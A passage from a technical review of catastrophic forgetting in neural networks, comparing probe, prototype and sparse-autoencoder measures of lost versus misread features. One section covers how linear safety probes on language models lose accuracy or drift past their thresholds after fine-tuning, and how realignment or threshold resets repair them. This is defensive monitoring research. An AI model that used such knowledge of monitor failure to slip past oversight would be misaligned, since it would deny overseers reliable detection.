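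In a real network, researchers train a linear probe on the old task's data after the network has learned later tasks, and use the probe as the new readout. They usually attribute the accuracy it recovers to features that were only misread, and any remaining shortfall to features that were lost. A misread feature needs only an updated readout, while a lost one needed protection during the later training. People who favor allowing features to move therefore expect the probe to recover most of the accuracy, while people who want to constrain features directly expect much of it to be unrecoverable.

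### How much accuracy a new readout recovers

*Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari, Asadi and colleagues, 2022) compared old heads with newly trained probes in networks that learned several image tasks, with a separate head for each task.

In one experiment, ResNet-18 learned CIFAR-100 in ten tasks of ten classes. The accuracies (%) on the first task were:

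| Method | Own head, just after task 1 | Own head, after task 10 | New probe, after task 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 82.2 | 20.8 | 64.8 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 82.1 | 36.2 | 70.1 |
| Replay, 5 images per class | 82.7 | 52.1 | 74.2 |
| Replay, 20 images per class | 82.4 | 61.3 | 76.0 |

The unprotected network finished about 40 points behind the network with the larger replay buffer when tested with its own head, and 11 points behind when tested with a new probe.

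The geometry of a layer's activations can also change a lot with little loss of information. When a ResNet learned five CIFAR-10 classes and then the other five, its accuracy on the first five fell from 85% to 64%, but the accuracy of a new probe on the last block fell only from 85.8% to 80.1%. An earlier study of the same set-up measured a CKA of just 0.22 between that block's activations before and after the network learned the second five classes.

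Davari and colleagues also tested EWC on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, then indoor scenes, bird species and flowers. With $\lambda$ at 8,000, EWC preserved ImageNet performance better than any other method they tried, measured with either the old head or a new probe. But it learned the new tasks much less well, reaching 42.1% accuracy on scenes and 38.3% on birds, compared with 56.9% and 54.5% for unprotected training. With $\lambda$ at 500, it learned the new tasks better, but its advantage in preserving features nearly disappeared. Unprotected training with a contrastive loss, which pulls together the activations of images from the same class, kept ImageNet probe accuracy close to that of the weaker EWC and learned scenes and birds better.

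Their conclusion is that unprotected networks often forget little in their representations, even when their heads fail.

### What the old task had added

A probe can score well on a task that the network has never trained on, because features from other tasks are often useful for it. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, argue that forgetting should therefore be measured against what the task itself added. Their relative forgetting is

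$$rF = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{later}}}{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}$$

where $r$ is the accuracy on a task just before the network trains on it, just after, and some tasks later. Invented numbers for a five-class task, where chance is 20%, show how much the denominator matters:

| | Before | Just after | Later | Points lost | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own head | 20% | 88% | 25% | 63 | 63/68 = 93% |
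| New probe | 72% | 86% | 73% | 13 | 13/14 = 93% |

In points, the head lost almost five times as much as the representation. Relative to what the task had added, both lost nearly everything.

The real results were similar. Hess and colleagues split MiniImageNet into 20 tasks of five classes, trained an unprotected network on 19 of them, and kept the last for testing. They repeated this with five different splits. For most tasks, the representation lost almost all of its gain as later tasks arrived, just as the head did. For the first few tasks, however, the loss in the representation levelled off after one or two further tasks.

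To find out why, they trained a second network on the same sequence with one task left out. This network couldn't remember anything from the missing task, but it could learn features that the task shared with the others. Just after a task, the network that had trained on it had a probe accuracy 12 to 23 points higher than the network that had not. By the end of the sequence, the difference was between 0.1 and 2.3 points for each of the nine tasks tested, and none was clearly different from zero. The features that still helped with the old task were therefore ones the network could have learned from the other tasks.

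This test also can't distinguish a network that kept a shared feature from one that learned it elsewhere, because both will score the same. The comparison shows that almost nothing specific to the task survived, but it can't show that the network lost its shared features and then relearned them.

The two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Many of Davari and colleagues' results concern the first task in a sequence, where Hess and colleagues also found the least forgetting, although Davari and colleagues found a similar pattern when they probed the other tasks. The choice of baseline also matters in the two-task CIFAR-10 experiment. A probe on the ResNet's first block scored 63.5%, a rough estimate of the accuracy that simple features allow. A probe on the last block initially scored 22 points higher, then lost 5.7 of those points, or about a quarter. The head lost about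 a third of its accuracy above chance. By this comparison, the proportional losses in the features and the head do not look very different, although an untrained network would be a better baseline than the first block.

The absolute figures are enough if the goal is only to make the old task work again, because a new readout can use a feature wherever it came from. The relative figures are much better evidence of whether the old features survived. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) accepts that a successful probe doesn't by itself show that task knowledge remains, so it also resets and retrains the classifier and measures how much performance returns. But a retrained classifier, like a probe, can use features from other tasks, so recovered performance doesn't by itself show that task knowledge remains either.

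### The cost of losing features

Lost features also matter for tasks the network hasn't been trained on yet. Hess and colleagues measured this with an ensemble that keeps a copy of the network after every task and trains a probe on the activations of all the copies together. The ensemble learns exactly as the unprotected network does, but it can't forget. The table gives the average probe accuracy on each task just after training on it and, for the task left out of training, the improvement over a network with random weights.

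| Method | Accuracy just after each task (%) | Gain on the unseen task (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Ensemble of copies | 86.4 | 36.5 |
| Replay, 20 images per class | 81.5 | 24.7 |
| Memory Aware Synapses | 79.2 | 25.9 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 85.2 | 32.1 |
| PackNet | 79.2 | 19.5 |

Much of the gain comes from the first task. With that task excluded, the ensemble gained almost three times as much as the unprotected network. The ensemble's representation is also larger, but the result held when it was reduced to fewer dimensions.

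Memory Aware Synapses, the weight penalty in this comparison, reduced relative forgetting but improved general features barely more than training without protection did. This is probably because the network learned less from each task. The leave-one-out test found no clear trace of task-specific information under this penalty or under replay, but it did find some under Learning without Forgetting, which constrains the network's outputs but not its weights. PackNet reserves separate weights for each task, so it forgot nothing, but its features were the least useful for the unseen task. These results are evidence against weight protection as a way to accumulate features, but they cover only one importance score and one kind of benchmark.

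### Heads that fail before features do

In *Heads collapse, features stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) distinguish shallow forgetting, which is the loss in accuracy at the head, from deep forgetting, which is the loss in accuracy of a new probe. They trained ResNets and vision transformers on three image datasets and varied the number of stored examples. A small replay buffer was enough to prevent deep forgetting, but preventing shallow forgetting took a far larger one. The gap between the two disappeared only when the network replayed nearly all the old data.

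They attribute the gap to late training, when a network tends to map the training examples of each class to nearly the same point. A few stored images then show little about how widely the rest of their class is spread. Many different boundaries separate the stored images perfectly, but most of them put some of the unstored images on the wrong side. The features would support a good boundary, but the stored images give the head too little information to find it.

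The gap was large when all classes shared one head and much smaller when each task had its own. Pretrained networks showed almost no deep forgetting, even with very little replay. But deep forgetting here means an absolute drop in probe accuracy, so Hess and colleagues' objection applies, most strongly to pretrained networks. The features of a pretrained network may support a good probe before it trains on the task, in which case that training adds little that could be forgotten.

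### Layers, width and the number of tasks

Kim and colleagues count only the mismatch that remains after the best linear map from new activations to old, so a small mismatch means that a new linear readout could do nearly as well as the old one did. They also derived an upper bound on the mismatch at a given layer:

$$U = \mu\,c\,R\;\frac{\omega^2+\omega}{\omega^2+1}$$

Here $R$ is the length of the largest activation vector at this layer on the old task. The relative drift in the layer below, $\omega$, is the largest change in any old input's activation there divided by the largest activation there. The constants $\mu$ and $c$ depend on how much the network's weights and ReLUs shrink the activations.

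The bound is 0 when $\omega = 0$ and reaches $\mu c R$ when $\omega = 1$. At $\omega = 1$, the layer below has drifted by as much as its largest activation. The bound peaks about 21% above $\mu c R$, at $\omega \approx 2.4$, and then slowly returns to $\mu c R$. If $\omega$ grows in proportion to the number of later tasks, forgetting should rise and then level off. The theory also predicts that wider networks take longer to reach the plateau, and that layers near the output may reach it sooner.

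The bound gives only weak support for the plateau. The proportional growth of drift is an assumption, and earlier theory shows only that drift grows no faster than this. Also, $\mu$ and $c$ are at least 1, so the final level of the bound is at least $R$. A linear map that sends every new activation to zero already achieves a mismatch of $R$, so the bound is uninformative at that level.

Kim and colleagues trained nine-block ResNets on 50 small tasks from CIFAR-100 and on 50 from ImageNet, and measured how well a new probe could still perform the first task. The probe's accuracy fell over roughly the next ten tasks and then stayed within a narrow range, and some useful information remained. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell further and levelled off sooner in later blocks, and it took longer to level off in wider networks.

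Probe accuracy was tracked only for the first task, so its plateau may not mean that a network stops losing old features. Hess and colleagues' results suggest that the network may instead keep learning the features that later tasks share with the first, which would stop probe accuracy from falling below the level those features support.

Davari and colleagues' results also agree on layers and width. In their two-task experiment, probe accuracy changed by about one point or less in the first five blocks and fell by almost six points in the last. Making ResNet-18 four times as wide raised the final probe accuracy on the first CIFAR-100 task from 64.8% to 70.5%. The old head's accuracy barely changed, from 20.8% to 21.2%, so anyone measuring only that would have missed the benefit of width.

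### How a single feature can be lost

Probe accuracy sums over many features at once. Masip and colleagues instead ask what happens to each feature's vector $\phi_i$ as it rotates and changes length. Their measure of how cleanly a layer encodes a feature is its allocated capacity:

$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i^{\top}\phi_i)^2}{\sum_j (\phi_i^{\top}\phi_j)^2}$$

The sum includes the feature itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, and a linear readout can recover it perfectly. Any overlap lowers the capacity, because the readout then picks up some of the other features as noise.

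For two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.6 between them, each has a capacity of $1/(1+0.6^2) = 0.74$. If training halves the length of one of them, its squared length becomes 0.25 and its product with the other becomes 0.3. Its capacity falls to

$$\frac{0.25^2}{0.25^2+0.3^2} = 0.41$$

and the capacity of the other rises to 0.92. Masip and colleagues call this kind of loss fading. Capacity also falls when one feature rotates towards another, which increases their overlap. Later layers can't restore capacity that an earlier layer has lost.

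The third way to forget is readout misalignment, in which the feature keeps its capacity but the old readout no longer matches the feature's direction or strength. In the fruit network, for example, yellowness and roundness started at right angles with a capacity of 1 each, and both still had about 0.99 after the harmful update, so a new readout could repair the damage.

To see which of these changes training would cause, they analysed a model whose features are known in advance. When it trains on a new task B with a readout $w$, the average change in a feature vector is

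$$\Delta\phi_i = -\eta\left(\sum_j \gamma_j\,\Sigma_{ij} - \beta_i\right)w$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\gamma_j$ is how strongly the readout relies on feature $j$, $\Sigma_{ij}$ is how often and how strongly features $i$ and $j$ are active together, and $\beta_i$ is how well feature $i$ predicts the new task's answers. If a feature never appears in task B, both $\Sigma_{ij}$ and $\beta_i$ are zero and its vector doesn't move. A feature is most at risk if it is often active during task B but tells the network nothing about the answers. Training then has no reason to keep it and many opportunities to disturb it.

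In simulations with 80 features in 20 dimensions, how much of the forgetting was misreading depended on how the tasks were related. When all tasks used the same features in the same way, the old readouts lost 21% of their accuracy but new probes lost almost none, because the features had become stronger and the old readouts were calibrated for weaker ones. When the tasks used the same features in opposite ways, the old readouts lost 33% and new probes lost 16%, even though capacity had increased. The features had probably moved relative to one another, so that interference the old solution had cancelled out was now unavoidable. A readout may therefore fail to recover a combination of features even when each feature has high capacity.

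Masip and colleagues found that depth made the losses worse. They added layers to the part of the model that encodes the features, without adding nonlinearities, so the deeper models could represent nothing that the shallower ones could not. Deeper models lost most of their capacity when tasks shared features but used them differently. When tasks used separate features, capacity hardly fell, but the model still forgot, apparently because the features had grown and the old readouts misread them. This fits the earlier argument that small changes add up across layers. The effect of depth may not carry over directly to practical networks, since Davari and colleagues' 101-layer ResNet kept slightly more probe accuracy on its first task than the 18-layer one. Skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, may explain some of the difference.

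### Features in trained networks

Masip and colleagues applied these measures to a small vision transformer that learned CIFAR-10 in five tasks of two classes, with a separate head for each task. They identified its features with a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder. It finds one set of features shared across several checkpoints and gives each feature a separate vector at each checkpoint. They tracked the five most important features for each task.

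Accuracy on old tasks fell while the overlap between features stayed fairly stable. The important feature vectors became shorter, which suggests fading. To test whether misalignment could explain the drop instead, a new head was built for each old task from the current feature vectors, weighted by their original importance. If the features had only been misread, this head should have restored the accuracy. It did for task 1, which shared features with task 2, but helped only slightly with the others.

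That result only slightly favours loss over misreading. The head was computed by a formula, and a probe trained on old data could have found a better one, so some of the accuracy that didn't return may still have been recoverable. The network had only six layers of width 128, and the crosscoder had only 192 features. Crosscoders can also find different features when retrained from a different random start. Some of the important features seemed to respond to backgrounds such as asphalt and grass, so preserving them wouldn't necessarily preserve what a person would call knowledge of dogs or trucks.

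When all classes shared one head, feature lengths fell less sharply and overlap increased more. The analysis of a shared head has an extra term that pushes active features away from the readouts of old classes, because the correct score for an old class is zero on every new image. How features are lost may therefore depend on whether the network is given the task's identity.

Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, used a trained map instead of a formula. They fitted a sparse autoencoder to a ResNet-18's activations just after it had learned a task, and recorded which features were regularly active. After a later task, they passed the new activations through the same autoencoder, and many of these features no longer appeared. When they first applied a linear map fitted from the new activations to the old ones, a large share of the missing features reappeared. With Learning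 without Forgetting on two Tiny-ImageNet tasks, almost all did. Recovery became slightly less complete over ten tasks.

EWC had about as many missing features as unprotected training, and more than Learning without Forgetting or a replay method. But the linear map recovered a larger share of EWC's missing features than it did for any other method except Learning without Forgetting. In this experiment, EWC's weight penalty did not hold features in place, though it seems to have kept their movement closer to a linear one that a new readout can undo. Filus and colleagues used a library's standard settings for EWC, so a different $\lambda$ might change this result.

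Without such a map, a fixed autoencoder can't distinguish a lost feature from a misread one. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 1B on four kinds of text and found that raw activations kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 with the originals, while the similarity of the autoencoder features fell as low as 0.56 in a late layer. The autoencoder came from the original model, so it is an old readout, and a small rotation of the activations can push many features across its activation threshold.

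### Behaviour changes quickly, features slowly

Most of these experiments compare a network before and after whole tasks. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, followed the change from the first training steps. They trained small transformers on an artificial language in which every symbol, at each of four levels, can be written in several equivalent ways. In the main experiment there were six ways, and the fine-tuning text used only three of them. That text left out the other three but did not penalise them.

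The share of deleted forms in the models' output soon fell from about half to nearly zero, but the models could still process these forms in the context. Replacing an equivalent form with a deleted one hardly changed the hidden activations, and the models still predicted what came next almost as well as possible. This ability deteriorated only after orders of magnitude more training.

Luo and colleagues also used a linear probe but, unlike the earlier tests, fitted it only on text with the surviving forms and then tested it on the deleted ones. The probe could succeed only if the model still represented both kinds of form in the same way. Because the grammar assigned its forms at random, the remaining text also couldn't teach the model what a deleted form meant. This largely addresses the objection that a probe may be using features learned elsewhere.

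They attribute the two speeds to different parts of the training signal. The average gradient pushes steadily against the deleted forms, while the loss of features is driven by noise from random batches, which has no consistent direction. With the Adam optimiser, each step is roughly $\eta$ in size, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. After $t$ steps, consistent movement adds up to about $\eta t$, but random movement only to about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The time to cover a given distance is therefore proportional to $1/\eta$ for the steady push and to $1/\eta^2$ for the noise. Tripling the learning rate should make suppression three times as fast and the loss of features nine times as fast.

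The measurements at three learning rates followed this pattern. A further test used a loss that stopped pushing against a token once the model had made it sufficiently unlikely. Suppression then stopped at a low level, but the features decayed on the same schedule as before, so continued pressure against the deleted forms did not cause the decay. This is the same kind of noise-driven drift that Pashakhanloo and Koulakov analysed in a linear network, except that here it eventually harmed predictions.

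Retraining on the full language gave a similar but less clear result. After a model had suppressed the deleted forms but before it lost the features, it relearned those forms on the upper three levels much faster than a new model learned them. Most of this advantage disappeared once the features had decayed. But relearning began to slow while the probe still worked almost perfectly, because the model first had to undo a suppression that kept growing stronger. Slow relearning is therefore not a reliable sign that features are gone. This test used a single training run.

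The same order appeared in a 34-million-parameter model trained on mixed English and French and then on English alone. It stopped writing French within 100 steps, and its representations of French sentences deteriorated only after that. An English and Turkish version behaved similarly. In two larger coding models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, output failed before the representations deteriorated only in some cases.

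These results suggest that a network first misreads or suppresses old features and later loses them. Hess and colleagues' networks lost most task-specific information within a few tasks, but that doesn't contradict this order. Their networks started from random weights and had to learn new classes for each task, which puts direct pressure on old features, whereas Luo and colleagues' fine-tuning gave the models nothing new to learn.

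### What a pull towards the old weights preserves

Luo and colleagues also compared two simple ways of constraining the weights during fine-tuning. Weight decay, a standard part of training, moves every weight a small fraction of the way towards zero at each step. The alternative moves every weight the same fraction of the way towards its pretrained value $\theta_0$:

$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta \qquad\text{or}\qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\lambda\,(\theta_0-\theta)$$

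Weight decay and a pull towards the pretrained weights both take about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps to have a large effect, and neither changed how quickly the models stopped producing the deleted forms. Strong weight decay destroyed the features earlier than noise alone would have. A strong pull towards the pretrained weights stopped the drift and kept the probe's accuracy close to 100% for the whole run, while a weak pull only delayed the loss of the features.

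Theory had predicted the same danger from weight decay. In Masip and colleagues' model, features that a new task doesn't use receive no gradient, but weight decay still makes them fade. Lanzillotta and colleagues derive the rate of fading for the last layer. Late in training without replay, what remains of an old class's average activation is multiplied by $1-\eta\lambda$ at every step. With $\eta\lambda = 0.00001$, 37% of it is left after 100,000 steps. They also found that weight decay helps by limiting the growth of the new classes' activations, which would otherwise mask the old signal. Its net effect can therefore vary with the network and the length of training.

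The experiment with a pull towards the starting weights is good evidence for weight anchoring. It shows that a penalty on weights can preserve features through long training without old data or a penalty on activations. The penalty needs no importance scores, because it treats all the weights it covers alike. The slow loss of features came from undirected noise, which moves the weights steadily further from where they started, and the pull directly opposes that movement.

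In the same experiment, the anchored models still stopped producing the deleted forms, so the anchor preserved the features without preserving the behaviour. Recovering performance on the old task would still require restoring the readout. The experiment also tested the anchor only on fine-tuning that removed options from a language the model already knew. It therefore gives little evidence of how much the anchor would hinder new learning, which was the main drawback of strong anchoring in Davari and colleagues' EWC experiment. Because the features affected predictions on the original language, a penalty weighted by importance on that language might protect them too, perhaps with less restriction elsewhere, but Luo and colleagues did not test one.

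## What happens to readers fitted before the change

A new probe can often recover a feature that has moved, but training one requires labelled examples of the old task, which may no longer be available. Some readers therefore stay in use, unchanged, after the network changes. Examples include the average activations that some image classifiers store for each old class and the linear probes that flag harmful requests to a language model.

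### Stored class averages

A network can classify images without a trained head. In *Semantic Drift Compensation for Class-Incremental Learning*, Yu, Twardowski and colleagues (2020) averaged the activations of each class's training images into a prototype, then assigned each new image to the class with the nearest prototype. Later training changes the activations but not the stored prototypes. Yu and colleagues use "semantic drift" for the gap between a class's true mean and its stored prototype.

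Suppose the fruit network stores (3, 1) as its grapefruit prototype and (2, 2) as its banana prototype. A fruit with yellowness 2 then counts as a grapefruit if its roundness is above 0.5. After the harmful update this cutoff rises to 0.78, so a grapefruit with roundness 0.7 is misclassified as a banana. Recomputing the prototypes from the same two fruits gives (2.7, 1.3) and (1.8, 2.2), and the cutoff returns to exactly 0.5.

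Recomputing takes old images. Yu and colleagues instead estimate the shift from the new task's images, whose activations they can record before and after training. If image $i$ starts at $z_i$ and moves by $\delta_i$, the estimated shift of an old class with prototype $\mu_c$ is

$$\hat\Delta_c = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\delta_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\|z_i-\mu_c\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

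Images that started close to the prototype count most, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly their weight falls with distance.

They tested this on a pretrained ResNet-18 that learned bird species or flowers in six tasks. The average accuracies (%) after the last task were:

| Training method | Birds, stored prototypes | Birds, corrected | Flowers, stored prototypes | Flowers, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
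| No protection | 37.4 | 49.3 | 29.1 | 35.3 |
| EWC | 54.2 | 56.4 | 79.6 | 83.9 |
| Memory Aware Synapses | 51.9 | 54.4 | 70.9 | 76.0 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 51.4 | 52.7 | 63.5 | 69.7 |

EWC raised accuracy more than the correction did. But the correction also helped the EWC networks, so the class means still moved enough under the weight penalty to lower accuracy by two to four points. Freezing the network after the first task, which stops drift completely, gave an accuracy of only 50.3% on birds and 76.9% on flowers.

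The estimate assumes that an old class moves the way nearby new images do. In the fruit network, the harmful update moves each fruit's representation in proportion to the fruit's activation at unit A. If every new fruit had yellowness 1 and roundness 0, the estimated shift would be (−0.1, 0.1), a third of the shift needed to correct the grapefruit prototype.

Gomez-Villa, Goswami and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *Exemplar-free Continual Representation Learning via Learnable Drift Compensation*. They use the current images to fit a map from old activations to new ones, then apply it to the stored prototypes. In the fruit network this map is linear. The new unit A is 0.9 times the old one, and the new unit B is the old B plus 0.1 times the old A. Two new fruits with different proportions of yellowness and roundness would be enough to determine the map.

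The difference matters more when a network starts from random weights and drifts further. Gomez-Villa and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on ten CIFAR-100 tasks, using Learning without Forgetting. Final accuracy was 40.5% with stored prototypes, 40.6% with Yu and colleagues' correction and 45.4% with a learned linear map. On 100 ImageNet classes, the figures were 44.0%, 42.6% and 51.4%. On CIFAR-100, the learned map did about as well as recomputing the prototypes from 20 stored images per old class.

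Recomputing the prototypes from all the old data worked even better, recovering most of the accuracy the network had seemed to lose. This shows that much of the lost accuracy came from misplaced prototypes. Gomez-Villa and colleagues also conclude that very little forgetting of the important features had occurred. That conclusion is too strong, because a recomputed prototype, like a retrained probe, can use features that the network learned from other tasks. Learning without Forgetting had also limited the damage to the features.

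More recent methods also address changes in the spread of a class. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Semantic Drift in Task-Agnostic Class-Incremental Learning*, fine-tune a pretrained vision transformer with low-rank adapters and estimate the shift in each class mean much as Yu and colleagues do. They add a training loss that discourages changes in the shape of each class's distribution. They then retrain the classifier without old images, using artificial activations drawn from the corrected distributions. *Adversarial Pseudo-replay for Exemplar-free Class-incremental Learning* (2025) instead corrects the spread after training. If a matrix $W$ maps old activations to new ones, a stored covariance $\Sigma$ becomes $W\Sigma W^{\top}$.

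### Probes on language models that later change

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then froze the probes and applied them to the same prompts after each of 12 updates. Five updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. The other seven fine-tuned the models with low-rank adapters on general instructions, safety or the removal of personal information. Duan merged the adapter into the weights in three of these seven and trained it on a quantized model in one (QLoRA).

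AUC measured how reliably each probe scored positive examples above negative ones. Quantization barely lowered it, with a median drop of at most 0.006, and left no probe below 0.70. Fine-tuning had a larger effect. The median drop was about 0.04 with ordinary adapters and 0.06 with QLoRA, and about 14% of the probes fell below 0.70. Merging an adapter made almost no difference, so the drop came from the change in the weights and not from the way the model was run.

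The type of probe mattered just as much. Across all updates, including quantization, the results were:

| What the probe detects | Median AUC before | Median change | Share losing at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% |
| Unsafe requests among similar safe ones | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% |

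Some of the loss in the first row may be due to the choice of updates, since two of them trained the model to rewrite text containing personal information. But safety training did not cause a similar loss in the probe in the last row.

Duan then retrained probes in 42 cases and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Duan also tested realignment, which needs no labels. Duan passed the same prompts through the old and new models, fitted a map $A$ from the new activations to the old ones, and gave the mapped activations to the old probe. Of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and realignment repaired them all. The criterion was lenient, since a repair counted if it recovered half the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70. But the most fragile probe recovered almost completely, with an AUC between 0.853 and 0.861 compared with 0.855 originally.

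If the map is linear, realignment produces another linear probe, because

$$w^{\top}(Ax) + b = (A^{\top}w)^{\top}x + b$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the old probe's weights and offset. Realignment is therefore a way to update a linear probe without labels, and it can't find anything that a linear probe on the new activations couldn't.

### Why a large rotation can cost little

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) found much less damage from what looks like a larger change. Tsatsos trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each model, its developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on 800,000 examples curated with DeepSeek-R1. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 30° to 35° in the reasoning models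 and by 17° to 34° in the chat models. Yet the probes' AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on a second set of prompts never used for training.

Movement in a linear probe's null space doesn't affect its output, so a large rotation can do little harm. If the safe and unsafe prompts form two equal round clouds and nothing else changes, the probe keeps a share $\cos\theta$ of the separation between them after a rotation by an angle $\theta$. For 30° that is 87%, which would lower an AUC of 0.93 only to 0.90. The probes on the reasoning models kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, more than the 82% to 86% expected from their angles, so some of the rotation probably happened in the null space.

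The successors were also slightly easier to probe, which hid some of the old probes' loss in performance. A probe trained on the successor had an AUC 0.006 to 0.033 higher than the old probe's in all eight comparisons. The old probes had therefore become somewhat outdated even where their AUC hadn't fallen.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Tsatsos used XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and safe prompts that contain the same alarming words, as did Duan's most stable probe. Tsatsos also did not test the kinds of probe that failed most often in Duan's benchmark. But the choice of data can't be the whole explanation. Bakker and Louizos (2026) also used XSTest in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, and standard probes on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 lost 8 to 10 points of AUC after small updates that trained the model to refuse.

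Other differences may matter. Duan read activations at the last token of a prompt in chat format, at six fixed layers, while Tsatsos averaged them over the last eight tokens of raw text and chose the layer that did best on training data. The model begins its answer right after the last token of a chat prompt, so fine-tuning on answers may change the activations there more than those at earlier tokens. Duan also updated chat models, while Tsatsos updated base models. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which of them keeps a probe working after an update.

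### A stable ranking with the wrong threshold

AUC measures only how a probe ranks prompts. A probe in use also needs a threshold, and an update can move scores past it without changing the ranking. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, and the threshold is set to flag 1% of them, which puts it 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If an update raises all scores, harmful and harmless, by 1.3 standard deviations, the AUC stays the same but the probe flags 15% of harmless prompts.

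In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept probes and thresholds fixed across 16 public model updates, including new versions and the step from base to chat model. In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 main comparisons, yet the share flagged at least doubled in ten of them and fell by at least half in another. None of these probes would have counted as stale under Duan's criteria, which use AUC.

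Tsatsos also found that, at their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. A probe that transfers well by AUC may therefore still need a new threshold.

Realignment often didn't fix the threshold in Shire and Kim's tests. The share of harmless prompts flagged was off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases when the map was fitted by ridge regression, and in 13 of 27 when it was only a rotation. The regression map may have done worse because it tends to shrink variation it can't predict, and a 1% threshold depends on the most extreme scores. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts worked much better and needed no new labels. In the first group of updates, it brought the average share flagged back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target.

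### Stale readers and lost information

Probes can fail much faster on a model that is still training. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained small transformers on templated stories and fitted probes to read facts, such as a character's name, from the activations. Within 1,500 further training steps, the frozen probes' accuracy had fallen to near chance in all three runs. The activations still encoded the facts, and a linear map with an added constant, fitted on about 7,000 unlabelled pairs of activations, fully restored the probes' accuracy.

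Dingeto also tested how simple this map could be. A rotation alone recovered about half of what the probes had lost, while nearly complete recovery required a more general map across 16 to 64 dimensions. This suggests that drift is not only a rotation, but the evidence is weak because only one of the three pairs compared a model with its own later checkpoint. The other two compared models trained separately from different random starts.

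In another experiment, an added training objective pulled activations towards a simplified reconstruction of themselves. Both old and new probes failed, so no realignment could have helped. Dingeto had trained a 160-million-parameter language model with an extra loss to keep 64 chosen words easy to detect in its activations. When training continued without that loss, newly fitted probes again did worse. Their AUC fell from about 0.99 to 0.80 in 2,000 steps, with most of the fall in the first 250. Linear probes could no longer read some of the information they had read before, although a more complex reader might still have found some of it.

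Both kinds of loss can occur together. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed a language model through reinforcement learning with a probe that identifies which item the prompt had paired with a given name. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and a refitted probe reached 0.792, recovering about half of the loss. They caution that this partial recovery doesn't separate rotation from lost information, since a refitted probe can also fall short because it has too few examples or the feature is no longer linear.

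When realignment restores the old accuracy, as in most of Duan's cases, a stale reader is the better explanation. This recovery is somewhat stronger evidence that the feature survived than a successful new probe is, because the realignment map is fitted without labels. But the map could still rebuild an old feature from others that usually occur with it, so the recovery doesn't prove that the original feature survived.

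### What each repair costs

Refitting requires labelled data. Tsatsos trained each probe on at most 450 labelled prompts, which is easy to repeat if someone has kept them. Refitting isn't possible for an image classifier whose old data has been deleted.

Realignment needs no labels, but it does need inputs similar to those the reader will be used on, and either a copy of the old network or its recorded activations. The map can also be much larger than the probe. The smallest model Tsatsos tested has a layer width of 3,584 activations, and a full map for a layer that size has about 12.8 million entries. The map can be folded into a linear probe, so running the probe takes no extra computation. But the map has to be fitted again after every update, and the threshold still has to be checked.

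Constraining training can prevent losses that neither repair can reverse, but only the people who train the model can do it, and they must choose in advance what to preserve. In Dingeto's language model, the extra loss term raised the language-modelling loss by an estimated 0.010 nats, indistinguishable from zero. Applying the term at every tenth step kept the AUC of new probes at 0.85 to 0.90, up from about 0.80 without it, but protected only the chosen words. Penalties that hold a whole layer's features in place don't require a list of words, but they can make new tasks harder to learn.

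## Penalising changes in activations: methods, results and costs

An activation penalty adds a term to the training loss that grows as a network's activations move away from their earlier values. Depending on the method, the penalty applies to the network's outputs, a whole hidden layer or a selected set of features. All of these methods need inputs on which to compare the old and new activations, but the old task's inputs are often unavailable by the time the network learns a new task.

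### Outputs, whole layers and the missing old inputs

Learning without Forgetting, which Zhizhong Li and Derek Hoiem introduced in 2016, holds only the outputs fixed. It gets around the missing data by using the new task's inputs. Before training starts, one records the old network's predictions on them, and training then minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y \mid x)\big)$$

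where $p_{\text{old}}$ stands for the recorded predictions. The hidden layers can change in any way that leaves these predictions alone.

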